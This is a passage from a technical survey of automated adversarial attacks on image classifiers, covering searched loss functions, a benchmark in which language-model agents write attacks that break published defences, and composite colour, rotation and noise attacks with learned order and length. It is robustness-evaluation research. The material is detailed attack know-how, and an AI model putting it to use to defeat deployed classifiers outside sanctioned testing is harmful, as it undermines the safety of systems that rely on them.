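A3 picks from loss formulas that people wrote, while other researchers have searched for the formulas themselves. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) represents each loss as a tree of mathematical operations, recombines trees by genetic programming, and scores each loss by running ten steps of PGD with it. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) similarly searches for whole attack programs, for attackers who see only the model's predicted label. It assembles the programs from basic operations inside a fixed template and tests them on a small, fast model. In *L-AutoDA* (2024), a language model writes the code of such attacks within an evolutionary algorithm.

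Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, provide evidence on what searched losses are worth. They combined four hand-written losses with four that earlier searches had found, and optimised all eight together. Their attack keeps $K$ altered copies of the image and looks for

$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_K\in S(x)}\;\min_{i=1,\dots,8}\;\max_{k=1,\dots,K}L_i(z_k,y).$$

The attack takes the highest value of each loss across the copies and tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. One copy can therefore raise some losses while another raises the rest. Guo and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations so that Auto-PGD can follow the gradient.

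The baseline was an ensemble of eight separate Auto-PGD runs, one per loss, on 17 RobustBench models. With five copies, the joint attack did better on ten models and worse on seven, with differences ranging from 0.20 points worse to 0.14 points better. But it needed less computation, since five copies for 50 steps take 250 gradient evaluations and eight runs take 400.

The choice of losses made a much larger difference. On all 17 models, the best of the eight separate runs used one of the searched losses. Guo and colleagues also compared two versions of the joint attack, with three losses and a single copy each, on four models. The version with three searched losses succeeded on 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points more images than the one with cross-entropy, margin and DLR. But the hand-written losses were all untargeted, and the targeted version of DLR is usually stronger. A comparison with targeted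 losses, using the same amount of computation, would show how much of this advantage remains.

### Language models that write attacks

A3 needs a model whose layers it can remove or replace, and research code rarely comes in that form. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can carry out the whole attack, starting from a defence's original code. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent has to produce altered versions of 1,000 images within a fixed budget, and a defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half its accuracy on clean images.

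General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four steps, and counted how many of the 51 published defences the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make this computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step FGSM attack | 13 |
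| Extend it to PGD and break the defence | 11 |

The largest drop in successes came before any attack had started, when the agent had to get unfamiliar code to run in a usable form. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. At the second step, the usual obstacle was a component without a gradient, which A3's gradient replacements address. In one case the agent wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, so the code ran but the gradient gave no useful direction.

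In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37%. On the simplified defences, Opus 4 broke 79%, Sonnet 75% and the ensemble 87%. Current models are much better at programming than these, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because a well-trained robust model can keep more than half of its accuracy under any attack.

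The benchmark mainly compares agents with one another, so its results do not show whether an agent finds stronger attacks than A3 once the code runs. The closest comparison is *Claudini* (2026), which targeted language models. In it, attack algorithms that an agent wrote clearly outperformed a conventional automated search. For image classifiers, an agent could also prepare the differentiable model and a search like A3's could then tune the attack. The agent would cost little, since Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence for the language model.

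## Composing colour changes, rotation and bounded noise

The combinations searched for so far mostly consist of attacks that share one perturbation budget. Hsiung and colleagues' composite semantic attack, posted in 2022 and published in 2023, instead combines six operations that each have their own budget. It shifts an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotates it, and adds $\ell_\infty$ noise. The search has to find a strength for each operation and an order in which to apply them.

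Earlier attacks had combined some of these changes. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted hue and saturation at random, without gradients. ReColorAdv, from Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), optimises a single function that maps every colour in the image to a nearby one. It can also add norm-bounded noise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tuned several types of perturbation in turn, but in a fixed order, and Hsiung and colleagues added the search over orders.

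### The six operations

Hue and saturation come from the HSV colour model, which describes a pixel by its position on a colour wheel (hue $h$, from 0 to $2\pi$), its colourfulness (saturation $s$, from 0 for grey to 1) and its lightness. The other operations work on the red, green and blue values $x$, which range from 0 to 1. After each operation, the attack clips the result to the valid range.

| Operation | Change | Interval for $\delta$ | Step size in the search |
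|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | $h+\delta$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ | $\pi/4$ |
| Saturation | $s\cdot\delta$ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |
| Brightness | $x+\delta$ | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | $x\cdot\delta$ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |
| Rotation | turn by $\delta$ degrees | −10 to 10 | 2.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ noise | $x+\delta$, with a separate $\delta$ for every value | ±8/255 (CIFAR-10), ±4/255 (ImageNet) | 2/255 or 1/255 |

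Rotation by an angle $\theta$ around the image centre $(c,c)$ relates the pixel positions $(i,j)$ and $(i',j')$ by

$$i'=c+\cos\theta\,(i-c)+\sin\theta\,(j-c),\qquad j'=c-\sin\theta\,(i-c)+\cos\theta\,(j-c).$$

At 10 degrees, the corner of a 32-by-32 image moves by almost four pixels.

Most of these intervals allow much larger changes to pixel values than the noise budget does. A brightness change of 0.2 moves every value by 51 levels out of 255, compared with eight for the noise. A contrast factor of 0.7 lowers a value of 200 to 140. The contrast operation multiplies the values instead of spreading them around a middle grey, so it also makes the image darker or lighter.

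The hue interval covers the whole colour wheel, so it is not really a limit. When a shift takes the hue past the end of the wheel, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper that preceded the full method, wraps it around, while the formula in the later paper clips it at $2\pi$. For example, shifting blue, which has a hue of $4\pi/3$, by $\pi$ gives $7\pi/3$, which wraps around to yellow but clips to red. With clipping, a shift of $\pi$ turns every hue from $\pi$ to $2\pi$ red. Anyone comparing results should therefore check which rule the code follows.

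### Tuning one parameter at a time

Apart from the noise, each operation has just one parameter per image. The attack draws a random starting value from the interval $[a,b]$ and then repeats the update

$$\delta^{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[a,b]}\!\left(\delta^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta^{t}}\right),\qquad \eta=\frac{2.5\,(b-a)}{2T}.$$

This is PGD on a single number, with step size $\eta$ and $T=10$ steps. The derivative takes one gradient evaluation, because it adds up the effects of $\delta$ on all values $z_i$ of the transformed image:

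$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\delta}.$$

For brightness, $\partial z_i/\partial\delta$ is 1 wherever clipping has no effect, so the derivative of the loss is the sum of the gradients at those pixels. If brightening the sky raises the loss but brightening the bird in front of it lowers the loss, the larger effect determines the direction of the brightness change. For contrast, each pixel's gradient is weighted by the pixel's value.

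Suppose the rotation starts at 3 degrees and the derivative stays positive. The angle rises to 5.5 and then 8 degrees. The next step would bring it to 10.5, so the attack clips it to 10. If the loss instead peaks at 6.5 degrees, the angle alternates between 5.5 and 8 without reaching the peak. Auto-PGD would halve its step size here, but the composite semantic attack keeps it fixed. According to the pseudocode in the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2023), the attack also passes on the last value it reached, which may not be the best one.

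After the ten steps, the next operation starts from the resulting image and tunes its own parameter. The noise follows the same procedure but has 3,072 parameters on a CIFAR-10 image. One pass through all six operations therefore takes 60 gradient evaluations.

### Learning the order

Six operations have $6!=720$ possible orders, and trying them all would take $720\times60=43{,}200$ gradient evaluations per image. Hsiung and colleagues instead allow at most five passes and revise the order after each one, which takes about 305 gradient evaluations, 300 for the parameters and five for the order.

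An order is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. To get a gradient, the method first writes the order as a matrix $Z$ with a row for each position and a column for each operation. In a strict order, each row and column contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The method relaxes this to a doubly stochastic matrix, which can have any non-negative weights as long as each row and column adds up to 1. For example, the first row might give hue a weight of 0.7 and rotation a weight of 0.3.

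The real adversarial image contains only one operation in each position, so its loss says nothing about the alternatives. The method therefore computes a surrogate image that blends all $n$ operations $A_j$ in every position according to their weights:

$$x^{(0)}=x,\qquad x^{(i)}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x^{(i-1)};\delta_j\big),\quad i=1,\dots,n.$$

The loss on the final blend $x^{(n)}$ depends smoothly on every weight, so one gradient evaluation shows how each weight affects it. The update is

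$$Z\leftarrow\mathcal S\!\left(\exp\!\left(Z+\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\right)\right),$$

where the exponential applies to each entry and makes it positive. $\mathcal S$ is Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats this 20 times. The result is very nearly doubly stochastic again.

Finally, an assignment step turns the weights back into a strict order. The paper's text names the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the order with the highest total weight, but its formula simply takes the largest entry in each row. The two can disagree. Consider the matrix

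$$\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.30&0.20\\0.40&0.35&0.25\\0.10&0.35&0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

Taking the largest entry in each row would use the first operation twice and omit the second. The Hungarian algorithm returns the order 1, 2, 3, with a total weight of 1.40. A United States patent on the method, *Composite adversarial attack model training for neural networks* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026), also specifies a Hungarian assignment.

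### A worked update with two operations

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4, and an attacker applies a brightness change of +0.1 and a contrast factor of 1.2. Applying brightness first gives $(0.4+0.1)\times1.2=0.60$, and applying contrast first gives $0.4\times1.2+0.1=0.58$. If the loss rises by 10 per unit of pixel value, the attacker prefers to apply brightness first because that order yields 0.2 more loss.

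The first column of $Z$ stands for brightness and the second for contrast, and all four weights start at 0.5.

1. In the first position, brightness alone would give 0.50 and contrast alone 0.48, so the blend is 0.49. In the second position, brightness turns 0.49 into 0.59 and contrast turns it into 0.588, so the final blend is 0.589.
2. The gradient for the second row is $10\times0.59=5.9$ and $10\times0.588=5.88$. A change in the first blend reaches the final one multiplied by $0.5\times1+0.5\times1.2=1.1$, so the gradient for the first row is $10\times1.1\times0.50=5.5$ and $10\times1.1\times0.48=5.28$.
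3. Adding the old weights, taking exponentials and normalising gives

$$\exp\begin{pmatrix}6.00&5.78\\6.40&6.38\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}403&324\\602&590\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathcal S\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}0.525&0.475\\0.475&0.525\end{pmatrix}.$$

4. The assignment step picks the larger total weight, $0.525+0.525$, and returns brightness first.

Only the difference between the sums of the two diagonals affects the outcome, because normalisation removes anything that a whole row or column has in common. In this example, that difference is $5.5+5.88-5.28-5.9=0.2$, which exactly equals the difference in loss between the two orders because both operations and the loss are linear. On a real network, the surrogate may be misleading, because a blend of a rotated and an unrotated image shows everything twice and the network may respond to it quite differently from either original.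 The method is a heuristic and does not guarantee the "optimal attack composition" described in the paper's abstract. Running all 120 orders of the five semantic operations on a few hundred images would show how close it comes to the optimum.

The published update also keeps only part of the preference from earlier passes. If the gradient disappeared after this first pass, the next update would move the weight of 0.525 back to about 0.512. In the 2021 version, Tsai and colleagues instead multiply the old weights by the exponential of the gradient, a method called mirror descent, so the weight would stay at 0.525. With the same gradient in both passes, the weight would rise to 0.537 under the published rule and 0.550 under the 2021 rule. A small difference in weights is enough to decide the order in the assignment step, so the choice of rule matters mainly when successive passes favour different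 orders.

### Scheduled against random order

Hsiung and colleagues' baseline is a random mode that reshuffles the operations after every pass. Both modes run for up to five passes, so they take nearly the same compute. They also allow the same operations within the same intervals, so the lower accuracy is the tighter upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the models.

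| Model | Five semantic operations, random order | Five semantic operations, learned order | With noise, random order | With noise, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50, undefended | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet34, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
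| CIFAR-10 ResNet50, trained on composed perturbations | 69.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) WideResNet34, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 47.3% | 34.7% | 22.6% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |

The learned order was stronger on every model whose accuracy the random order had not already reduced to zero. On average, it raised the attack success rate by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the six-operation attack on CIFAR-10 ten times with different starting values and found a statistically significant difference for every model (p < 0.001).

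The choice of operations in an attack can matter as much as their order. With a learned order, the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet50 had 30.8% robust accuracy against hue, saturation and noise, but 18.8% against hue, rotation and noise.

The implementation also made a large difference. In 2021, Tsai and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 with the same training method and the same clean accuracy of 87.0%, using the same intervals. Their six-operation attack reduced accuracy to 26% with random order and 16.1% with a learned order. The later version reduced it to 10.8% with random order, so switching to the newer code would have strengthened the attack more than learning the order did with the old code. Other details of the code may have changed besides the hue rule and the matrix update, and the papers do not isolate the cause.

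### Why noise works better at the end

Hsiung and colleagues tested the effect of attack order alone by pairing each semantic operation with $\ell_\infty$ noise and running both orders on ImageNet. The table shows attack success rates.

| Semantic operation | $\ell_\infty$-trained model, noise last | $\ell_\infty$-trained model, noise first | Model trained on composed perturbations, noise last | Model trained on composed perturbations, noise first |
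|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% | 60.8% | 56.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% | 59.7% | 57.2% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% | 64.2% | 57.6% |

Applying the noise last made the attack stronger in all ten comparisons, although the 0.1-point difference for hue on the second model is well within the variation between runs. A third model, trained with a faster method, showed the same pattern, with differences of 2.6 to 7.4 points. The undefended model misclassified nearly every image in either order.

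A semantic operation applied after the noise can weaken it. Rotation blurs the noise, and a contrast factor of 0.7 shrinks noise of four levels to 2.8. But a contrast factor of 1.3 would enlarge the same noise to 5.2 levels.

Brightness needs a different explanation. Adding a constant and adding noise give the same result in either order, except for values that reach 0 or 1, so both orders can produce almost the same images. Yet their success rates on the $\ell_\infty$-trained model differ by more than five points. Most of this gap must come from tuning the operations one at a time. An attack that adds noise last can fit roughly 150,000 noise values to the brightness it has already chosen, while one that adds noise first fits them to the original brightness and can then adjust only the brightness constant. A better optimiser could close much of the gap without changing the order.

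In one example, Hsiung and colleagues apply all six operations to a photograph of a warplane. The $\ell_\infty$-trained model still recognises the plane when noise comes first, followed by hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast. It fails when the noise comes after hue, saturation and rotation. *CARBEN*, an interactive demo by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), lets visitors rearrange a set of prepared examples, but the panel where they set the strength of each operation always applies the noise first. That panel may therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

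These results suggest comparing the learned order with a simple baseline, a fixed order with noise at the end. Five random shuffles of six operations put the noise last at least once only about 60% of the time, so some of the learned order's advantage may come from putting the noise last. That can't explain the whole advantage, because learning the order also helped when the attack used no noise. The published code, *Composite-Adv*, has a fixed-order mode, so running this baseline should take little extra work.

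### Joint optimisation, grid search and early stopping

Tuning all parameters jointly was generally weaker than tuning them one at a time, as described earlier. For the six-operation attack on the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet50, the success rates show this with random and learned orders alike:

| Tuning method | Random order | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters jointly | 57.7% | 72.0% |
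| One parameter at a time | 87.6% | 95.8% |

Learning the order helped with both tuning methods, and in all 24 comparisons that Hsiung and colleagues made using joint tuning. But the tuning method mattered more on this model, since one-at-a-time tuning with a random order beat joint tuning with a learned order. Running joint tuning for 60 steps per pass instead of ten would show how much of its disadvantage comes from using less computation.

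Grid search tries every combination of a few preset values and needs no gradients. It is feasible only for the five semantic operations, because the noise has thousands of parameters. With $K$ values per operation, it needs $K^5$ runs of the model for a single order of the operations. Nine evenly spaced values, which match the step size of the gradient search (2.5 degrees for rotation, for example), require $9^5=59{,}049$ runs per image. The gradient search used five starting points and ten steps for each of the five operations, or $5\times10\times5=250$ gradient evaluations.

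Hsiung and colleagues report that the gradient search had a consistently higher success rate than grid search and took far less time. They used one fixed order, so the comparison covers only the strength of the operations. A sufficiently fine grid would eventually come close to the best possible combination, since it can't get stuck at a local peak of the loss, but the number of model runs grows too quickly with the number of operations for this to be practical. A grid is more feasible for one or two operations. For rotation alone, a grid of 81 angles a quarter of a degree apart takes only 81 runs of the model and would be a useful check on the ten-step search.

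The attack tests the image before every update and stops once the model misclassifies it. This early stopping adds about two points to the success rate, but it also means that the rate reported for "six operations" includes images broken by only some of them, sometimes by hue alone. Hsiung and colleagues switch early stopping off during training so that the model encounters all the operations.

### Criticism and work since 2024

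*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness against several attacks, criticises the choice of operations. It argues that global transformations are weaker than ReColorAdv or StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels individually, so results from the CARBEN leaderboard may not reflect robustness to multiple attacks. The criticism is fair for single operations. Hue, the strongest of the five semantic ones, left the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 model with 70.8% accuracy. But all five together left it with 21.3%, so operations that are weak alone can be strong in combination. Accuracy under these six operations is still a poor guide to accuracy under a composition with more flexible changes, which might be even lower.

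Later work treats composition as one of several ways to define robustness to multiple attacks. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) distinguishes the average over attacks, the worst case over separate attacks, and the worst sequence of attacks on one image. It describes the last two as more realistic for security, because an attacker would keep looking for weaknesses and can often combine different changes to an image.

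Many evaluations still test attacks only separately. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports accuracy under each of twelve kinds of attack, including ReColorAdv, as well as the average and the union accuracy, which is measured against an ensemble of all twelve. One $\ell_\infty$-trained model had an average accuracy of 61.67% and a union accuracy of 13.2%, although no single attack reduced its accuracy below 30%. Adding a composed attack could lower the union accuracy further if the model misclassifies images that it gets right under each attack alone.

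The patent by Chen and colleagues, which IBM and National Tsing Hua University hold, appeared in May 2026. Its claims extend the idea beyond images to text, audio and video, using gradient descent to learn the order and strength of several perturbations. For any type of data, the operations need parameters through which the attack can compute a gradient. This requirement is harder to meet for text, where replacing a word is a discrete change.

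*NAPPure* (2025) is a defence that tries to undo the changes before classification by estimating the clean image and the transformation parameters together. One experiment tests it against an attack that combines four types of perturbation on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The defence retained some robustness, while the baseline methods were clearly weak. The attack used each perturbation at reduced strength to avoid changing the image's meaning too much, whereas Hsiung and colleagues let every operation use its full interval even when all six act on the same image.

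## Letting the search choose the length of a semantic chain

Hsiung and colleagues' composite semantic attack uses every operation exactly once per pass, so five operations always make a sequence of five. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by letting the search repeat or omit operations, with up to eight in a sequence. In its opening example, applying rotation and saturation twice each instead of once lengthened a sequence from three operations to five and raised its success rate on ImageNet from 23.8% to 35.5%.

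### The search space and the two objectives

The search covers the five semantic operations without bounded noise. It numbers them 0 for hue, 1 for saturation, 2 for rotation, 3 for brightness and 4 for contrast, and a candidate is a list of five to eight such numbers. That gives

$$5^5+5^6+5^7+5^8=487{,}500$$

sequences, compared with only $5!=120$ orders when each operation appears once. An operation that appears twice gets half its usual interval each time, so two rotations may turn the image by up to 5 degrees each instead of 10. Sun and colleagues intend this to keep the total change within the original limits, which is clearer for rotation than for some other operations.

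Each sequence has two scores, and the search tries to make both small:

$$f_1=\text{robust accuracy},\qquad f_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i-x_i\|_2.$$

The second is the average $\ell_2$ distance between the altered images $z_i$ and the originals $x_i$, which Sun and colleagues use to measure how natural the results look. These distances are far larger than in norm-bounded attacks. A typical value on CIFAR-10 is 12.7, about 25 times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to changing every value by about 58 levels out of 255.

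### NSGA-II alternating with neighbourhood search

The search starts with 20 random sequences and runs for 20 iterations. Each iteration has two halves. First, NSGA-II creates 20 new sequences and keeps the best 20 of the resulting 40. Then a neighbourhood search tries to improve one of the survivors:

1. Pick a sequence at random from those that no other sequence dominates.
2. Go through its positions one by one. At each position, try the four other operations and keep the best replacement if it improves the sequence.
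3. Repeat this until no single replacement helps.
4. Append a random operation and improve the longer sequence in the same way, unless the sequence already has eight operations.
5. Put the best sequence found at either length back into the population.

For example, the sequence [2,1,0,1,4] has four neighbours that differ in the first position, which begin with 0, 1, 3 and 4. A sequence of length $k$ has $4k$ neighbours. According to the pseudocode, the neighbourhood search therefore evaluates at least 32 sequences per iteration, or 640 over the run, while NSGA-II evaluates about 420.

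Each evaluation takes little compute because every operation takes only one gradient step. Scoring 1,500 sequences of length eight on the 500 CIFAR-10 search images would take at most 6 million gradient evaluations, about twice as many as Mao and colleagues need to score their best chain once.

To judge improvements by a single score, the neighbourhood search minimises $f_1+\lambda f_2$ with $\lambda=1$. The balance between the two terms depends on the units of robust accuracy. If accuracy is a share between 0 and 1, as in Sun and colleagues' formula, lowering it from 43% to 30% counts only as much as shrinking a distance of 12.7 by 1%. If it is a percentage, the same fall outweighs the entire distance. Sun and colleagues report that a smaller $\lambda$ led to lower accuracy and a larger one to smaller distances, as expected with either unit.

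They also varied how many operations the neighbourhood search may append in one iteration, and got the same results with limits of five and seven. This is to be expected, because a sequence that starts with five operations reaches the maximum of eight after three additions.

### Results with longer sequences

Sun and colleagues ran the search on an undefended VGG19 network and chose by hand one sequence from the resulting trade-offs. For CIFAR-10 this was [2,1,0,1,4,2,3], which stands for rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness. They applied the sequence to VGG19 and four other undefended models, using all 10,000 test images. The table compares the sequence's attack success rate with that of the five operations used once each.

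| Model | Fixed order, five operations | Fixed order, seven operations | Learned order, five operations | Learned order, seven operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.4% | 67.7% | 77.7% | 85.2% |
| ResNet18 | 45.6% | 64.6% | 70.9% | 83.5% |
| GoogleNet | 44.5% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 48.0% | 66.1% | 73.5% | 83.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 53.0% | 70.9% | 79.4% | 88.7% |

The fixed sequence applies its five operations in numerical order, from hue to contrast. The first two columns of results therefore compare a searched sequence with an unsearched one, and the gain of 14 to 22 points combines the effects of order and length. In the last two columns, the attack rearranges the operations while it runs, so the searched order matters much less. The gain there is 7 to 13 points, and most of it probably comes from the second rotation and second saturation change.

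Learning the order still helped more than searching for a longer sequence. On all five models, the ordinary five operations in learned order beat the seven in fixed order, but took much longer (381 seconds compared with 46 on VGG19).

On ImageNet, the search chose the sequence brightness, contrast, rotation, hue, saturation, brightness, rotation and saturation. Sun and colleagues tested it on 500 images. The five-operation baseline already caused the models to misclassify most of the images they had initially classified correctly. With the operations in a fixed order, the longer sequence raised the success rate from 88.4% to 97.2% on VGG19 and from 70.9% to 87.8% on GoogleNet. With a learned order, it changed the success rate by between −0.6 and 4.3 points.

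The longer sequences also usually produced smaller distances, but the difference was slight on CIFAR-10 in fixed order (12.61 versus 12.70 on VGG19, for instance). Sun and colleagues report that success rates against models trained on composed perturbations rose by 5 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 15 to 20 points on ImageNet.

### How strong was the baseline?

The five-operation baseline ran two gradient steps per operation, whereas Hsiung and colleagues had used ten in their own evaluation. Sun and colleagues chose two to be fair, because their own sequences take one step per operation. A pass through the baseline's five operations therefore takes ten gradient evaluations, compared with seven for a seven-operation sequence. This difference could explain the shorter running times they report.

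Ten steps might not have helped the baseline much. Hsiung and colleagues' five semantic operations, run with ten steps and a learned order, had success rates of 53.6% and 68.3% on two undefended CIFAR-10 models, below all five two-step results in the table. The models differ, so this doesn't show that fewer steps are better, but it gives no sign that using two steps severely weakened the attack. Running the baseline with ten steps on the same models would show whether the extra steps help.

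### Separating length from search

Sun and colleagues also ran an ablation, switching parts of the method on and off, which gives a better idea of where the gain comes from. They used an ImageNet model defended by fast adversarial training, a form of training on attacked images that takes less compute.

| Search | Sequence found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed length | rotation, hue, saturation, brightness, contrast | 25.8% |
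| Neighbourhood, fixed length | brightness, contrast, rotation, hue, saturation | 32.1% |
| Random, variable length | brightness, contrast, rotation, hue, saturation, brightness, rotation, saturation | 43.6% |
| Neighbourhood, variable length | hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast, rotation, brightness, saturation | 55.0% |

Allowing longer sequences added more points than changing the search method. Longer sequences added 17.8 points with random search and 22.9 with neighbourhood search, while switching from random to neighbourhood search added 6.3 points at fixed length and 11.4 at variable length.

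The third sequence begins with the same five operations as the second and then repeats three of them, so the additional operations alone raised the success rate from 32.1% to 43.6%. The third and fourth sequences contain the same eight operations, so the 11.4-point difference in their success rates comes from order, apart from chance in the random starting values.

The sequence credited to random search is the same one that Sun and colleagues found by searching on VGG19 and used in their main ImageNet tests. There are 390,625 possible sequences of length eight, so a random search is unlikely to have found it independently. The last two rows may therefore compare a sequence found on another model with one found on this model, rather than two search methods.

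The other reason is that, in their main comparison, Sun and colleagues describe the advantage over the baseline on fast adversarial training as slight, which is hard to reconcile with gaps of this size. They don't state how many gradient steps or random candidates they used in the ablation. At fixed length, no search is needed anyway, because an evaluator can try all 120 orders.

### Does the evolutionary half help?

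The ablation tests neighbourhood search but not NSGA-II. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on NSGA-II in *TESTNAV*, which studies a related problem. They combined four image corruptions (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation), each at one of six levels including "off" and always applied in the same order. This gives only $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations, so they could evaluate every one on 10,000 images and determine the true Pareto front between loss of accuracy and similarity to the original.

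They then measured how quickly different searches found the combinations on this front, averaging over ten runs. A score of 1 would mean finding them all immediately, and random search scores about 0.5. With a standard measure of structural similarity between images, NSGA-II scored 0.704, compared with 0.557 for a search that moves to the best neighbouring combination, 0.540 for a genetic algorithm with a single combined score, and 0.510 for random search.

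Arif and colleagues also tested models for text and program code. Across all eight pairings of task and similarity measure, NSGA-II came first in only three. They had tuned its settings on the same tasks, which may have slightly inflated its results. Finding the whole front required evaluating between 35.8% and 89.3% of all combinations, so in a space this small, trying every combination takes at most about three times as many evaluations.

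Their results also show that the second objective affects what a search returns. The front had 27 combinations under both image similarity measures, but only six used three or more corruptions under structural similarity, compared with 16 under a measure that compares whole sets of images. Sun and colleagues' preference for a small $\ell_2$ distance may affect their sequences in a similar way.

### Why repeating an operation might help

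To find out why longer sequences are stronger, Sun and colleagues attacked one defended model using only rotation. They chose rotation because splitting its interval keeps the total range at ±10 degrees.

| Rotations in a row | Steps per rotation | Gradient evaluations | Success rate | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8.3% | 58.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.3% | 65.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 8.7% | 49.9 |
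| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9.7% | 49.0 |

Their main explanation is that the attack draws a new random starting value each time it performs an operation, so repeating an operation helps the attack escape a local optimum.

The effect is small. At two gradient evaluations, two rotations beat one by only 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues say they used a CIFAR-10 model, but two of the distances exceed 55.4, the largest possible for a 32-by-32 image with values from 0 to 1, so the numbers more likely come from ImageNet. On 500 ImageNet images, the full 1.3-point fall in accuracy from one single-step rotation to three would amount to six or seven images. The success rate of Hsiung and colleagues' rotation attack on ImageNet had a standard deviation of up to 0.9 points.

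Still, the explanation is plausible, because gradient steps are known to work badly for rotation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about 10% of their size. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 200 gradient steps from one random start reduced accuracy from 92.62% to 62.69%. Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift reduced it to 20.13%, and trying a grid of 775 combinations reduced it to 2.80%. Ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps on all 13 models they tested. Their plots of the loss against angle and shift showed many low peaks where a gradient attack can get stuck.

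*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and shifts. In *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024), attacks that changed only colours generally did more damage than attacks that included rotation. The paper also attributes this to an uneven loss surface for the angle.

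The step size may make fresh starts especially useful. Under Hsiung and colleagues' rule, a single step is 1.25 times as long as the interval, so it always ends at one of the limits. If Sun and colleagues kept this rule, a single rotation can end only at −10 or +10 degrees, and the attack tries angles in between only as random starts. Two 5-degree rotations in opposite directions can also cancel out, which would explain the smaller distances.

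Composition could also have an effect of its own, because a series of rotations produces an image that no single rotation quite matches. Each rotation recomputes the pixel values by averaging neighbouring ones, so three rotations blur the image more than one. Turning an image one way and back again can also cut off its corners.

To test the first explanation, an evaluator could run a single rotation over the full ±10 degrees from three random starts, taking one step from each, and count an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. This uses three gradient evaluations, the same as three rotations in a row. If the two success rates match, repeating the rotation does no more than restarting the attack would.

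A direct test for composition would take the images that fool the model only after repeated rotation, add up each image's angles, and rotate the original once by the total. For example, rotations of 3, 2 and −1 degrees would become one rotation of 4 degrees. If the single rotation also fools the model, the repetition only helped to find the angle. If neither that rotation nor any other angle in a fine grid fools the model, the blur or missing corners from repeated rotation must have caused the error.

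Mixed sequences need a different control because other operations come between the two rotations. For CIFAR-10, an evaluator could compare five runs of the seven-operation sequence with seven runs of the best five-operation order, starting each run from a new random point. With one step per operation, each set of runs takes 35 gradient evaluations per image.

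## Reusing a found policy on other models

Searching for a policy can take days of GPU time, so an evaluator will want to reuse the result, as Sun and colleagues did with their semantic sequence. An evaluator can usually compute the gradients of each new model and rerun the policy on it. An attacker often lacks those gradients and can only produce altered images on a substitute model and send them to the target. A policy that does well when rerun on a new model can do badly when its images are transferred, and vice versa.

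### Rerunning a policy with gradient access

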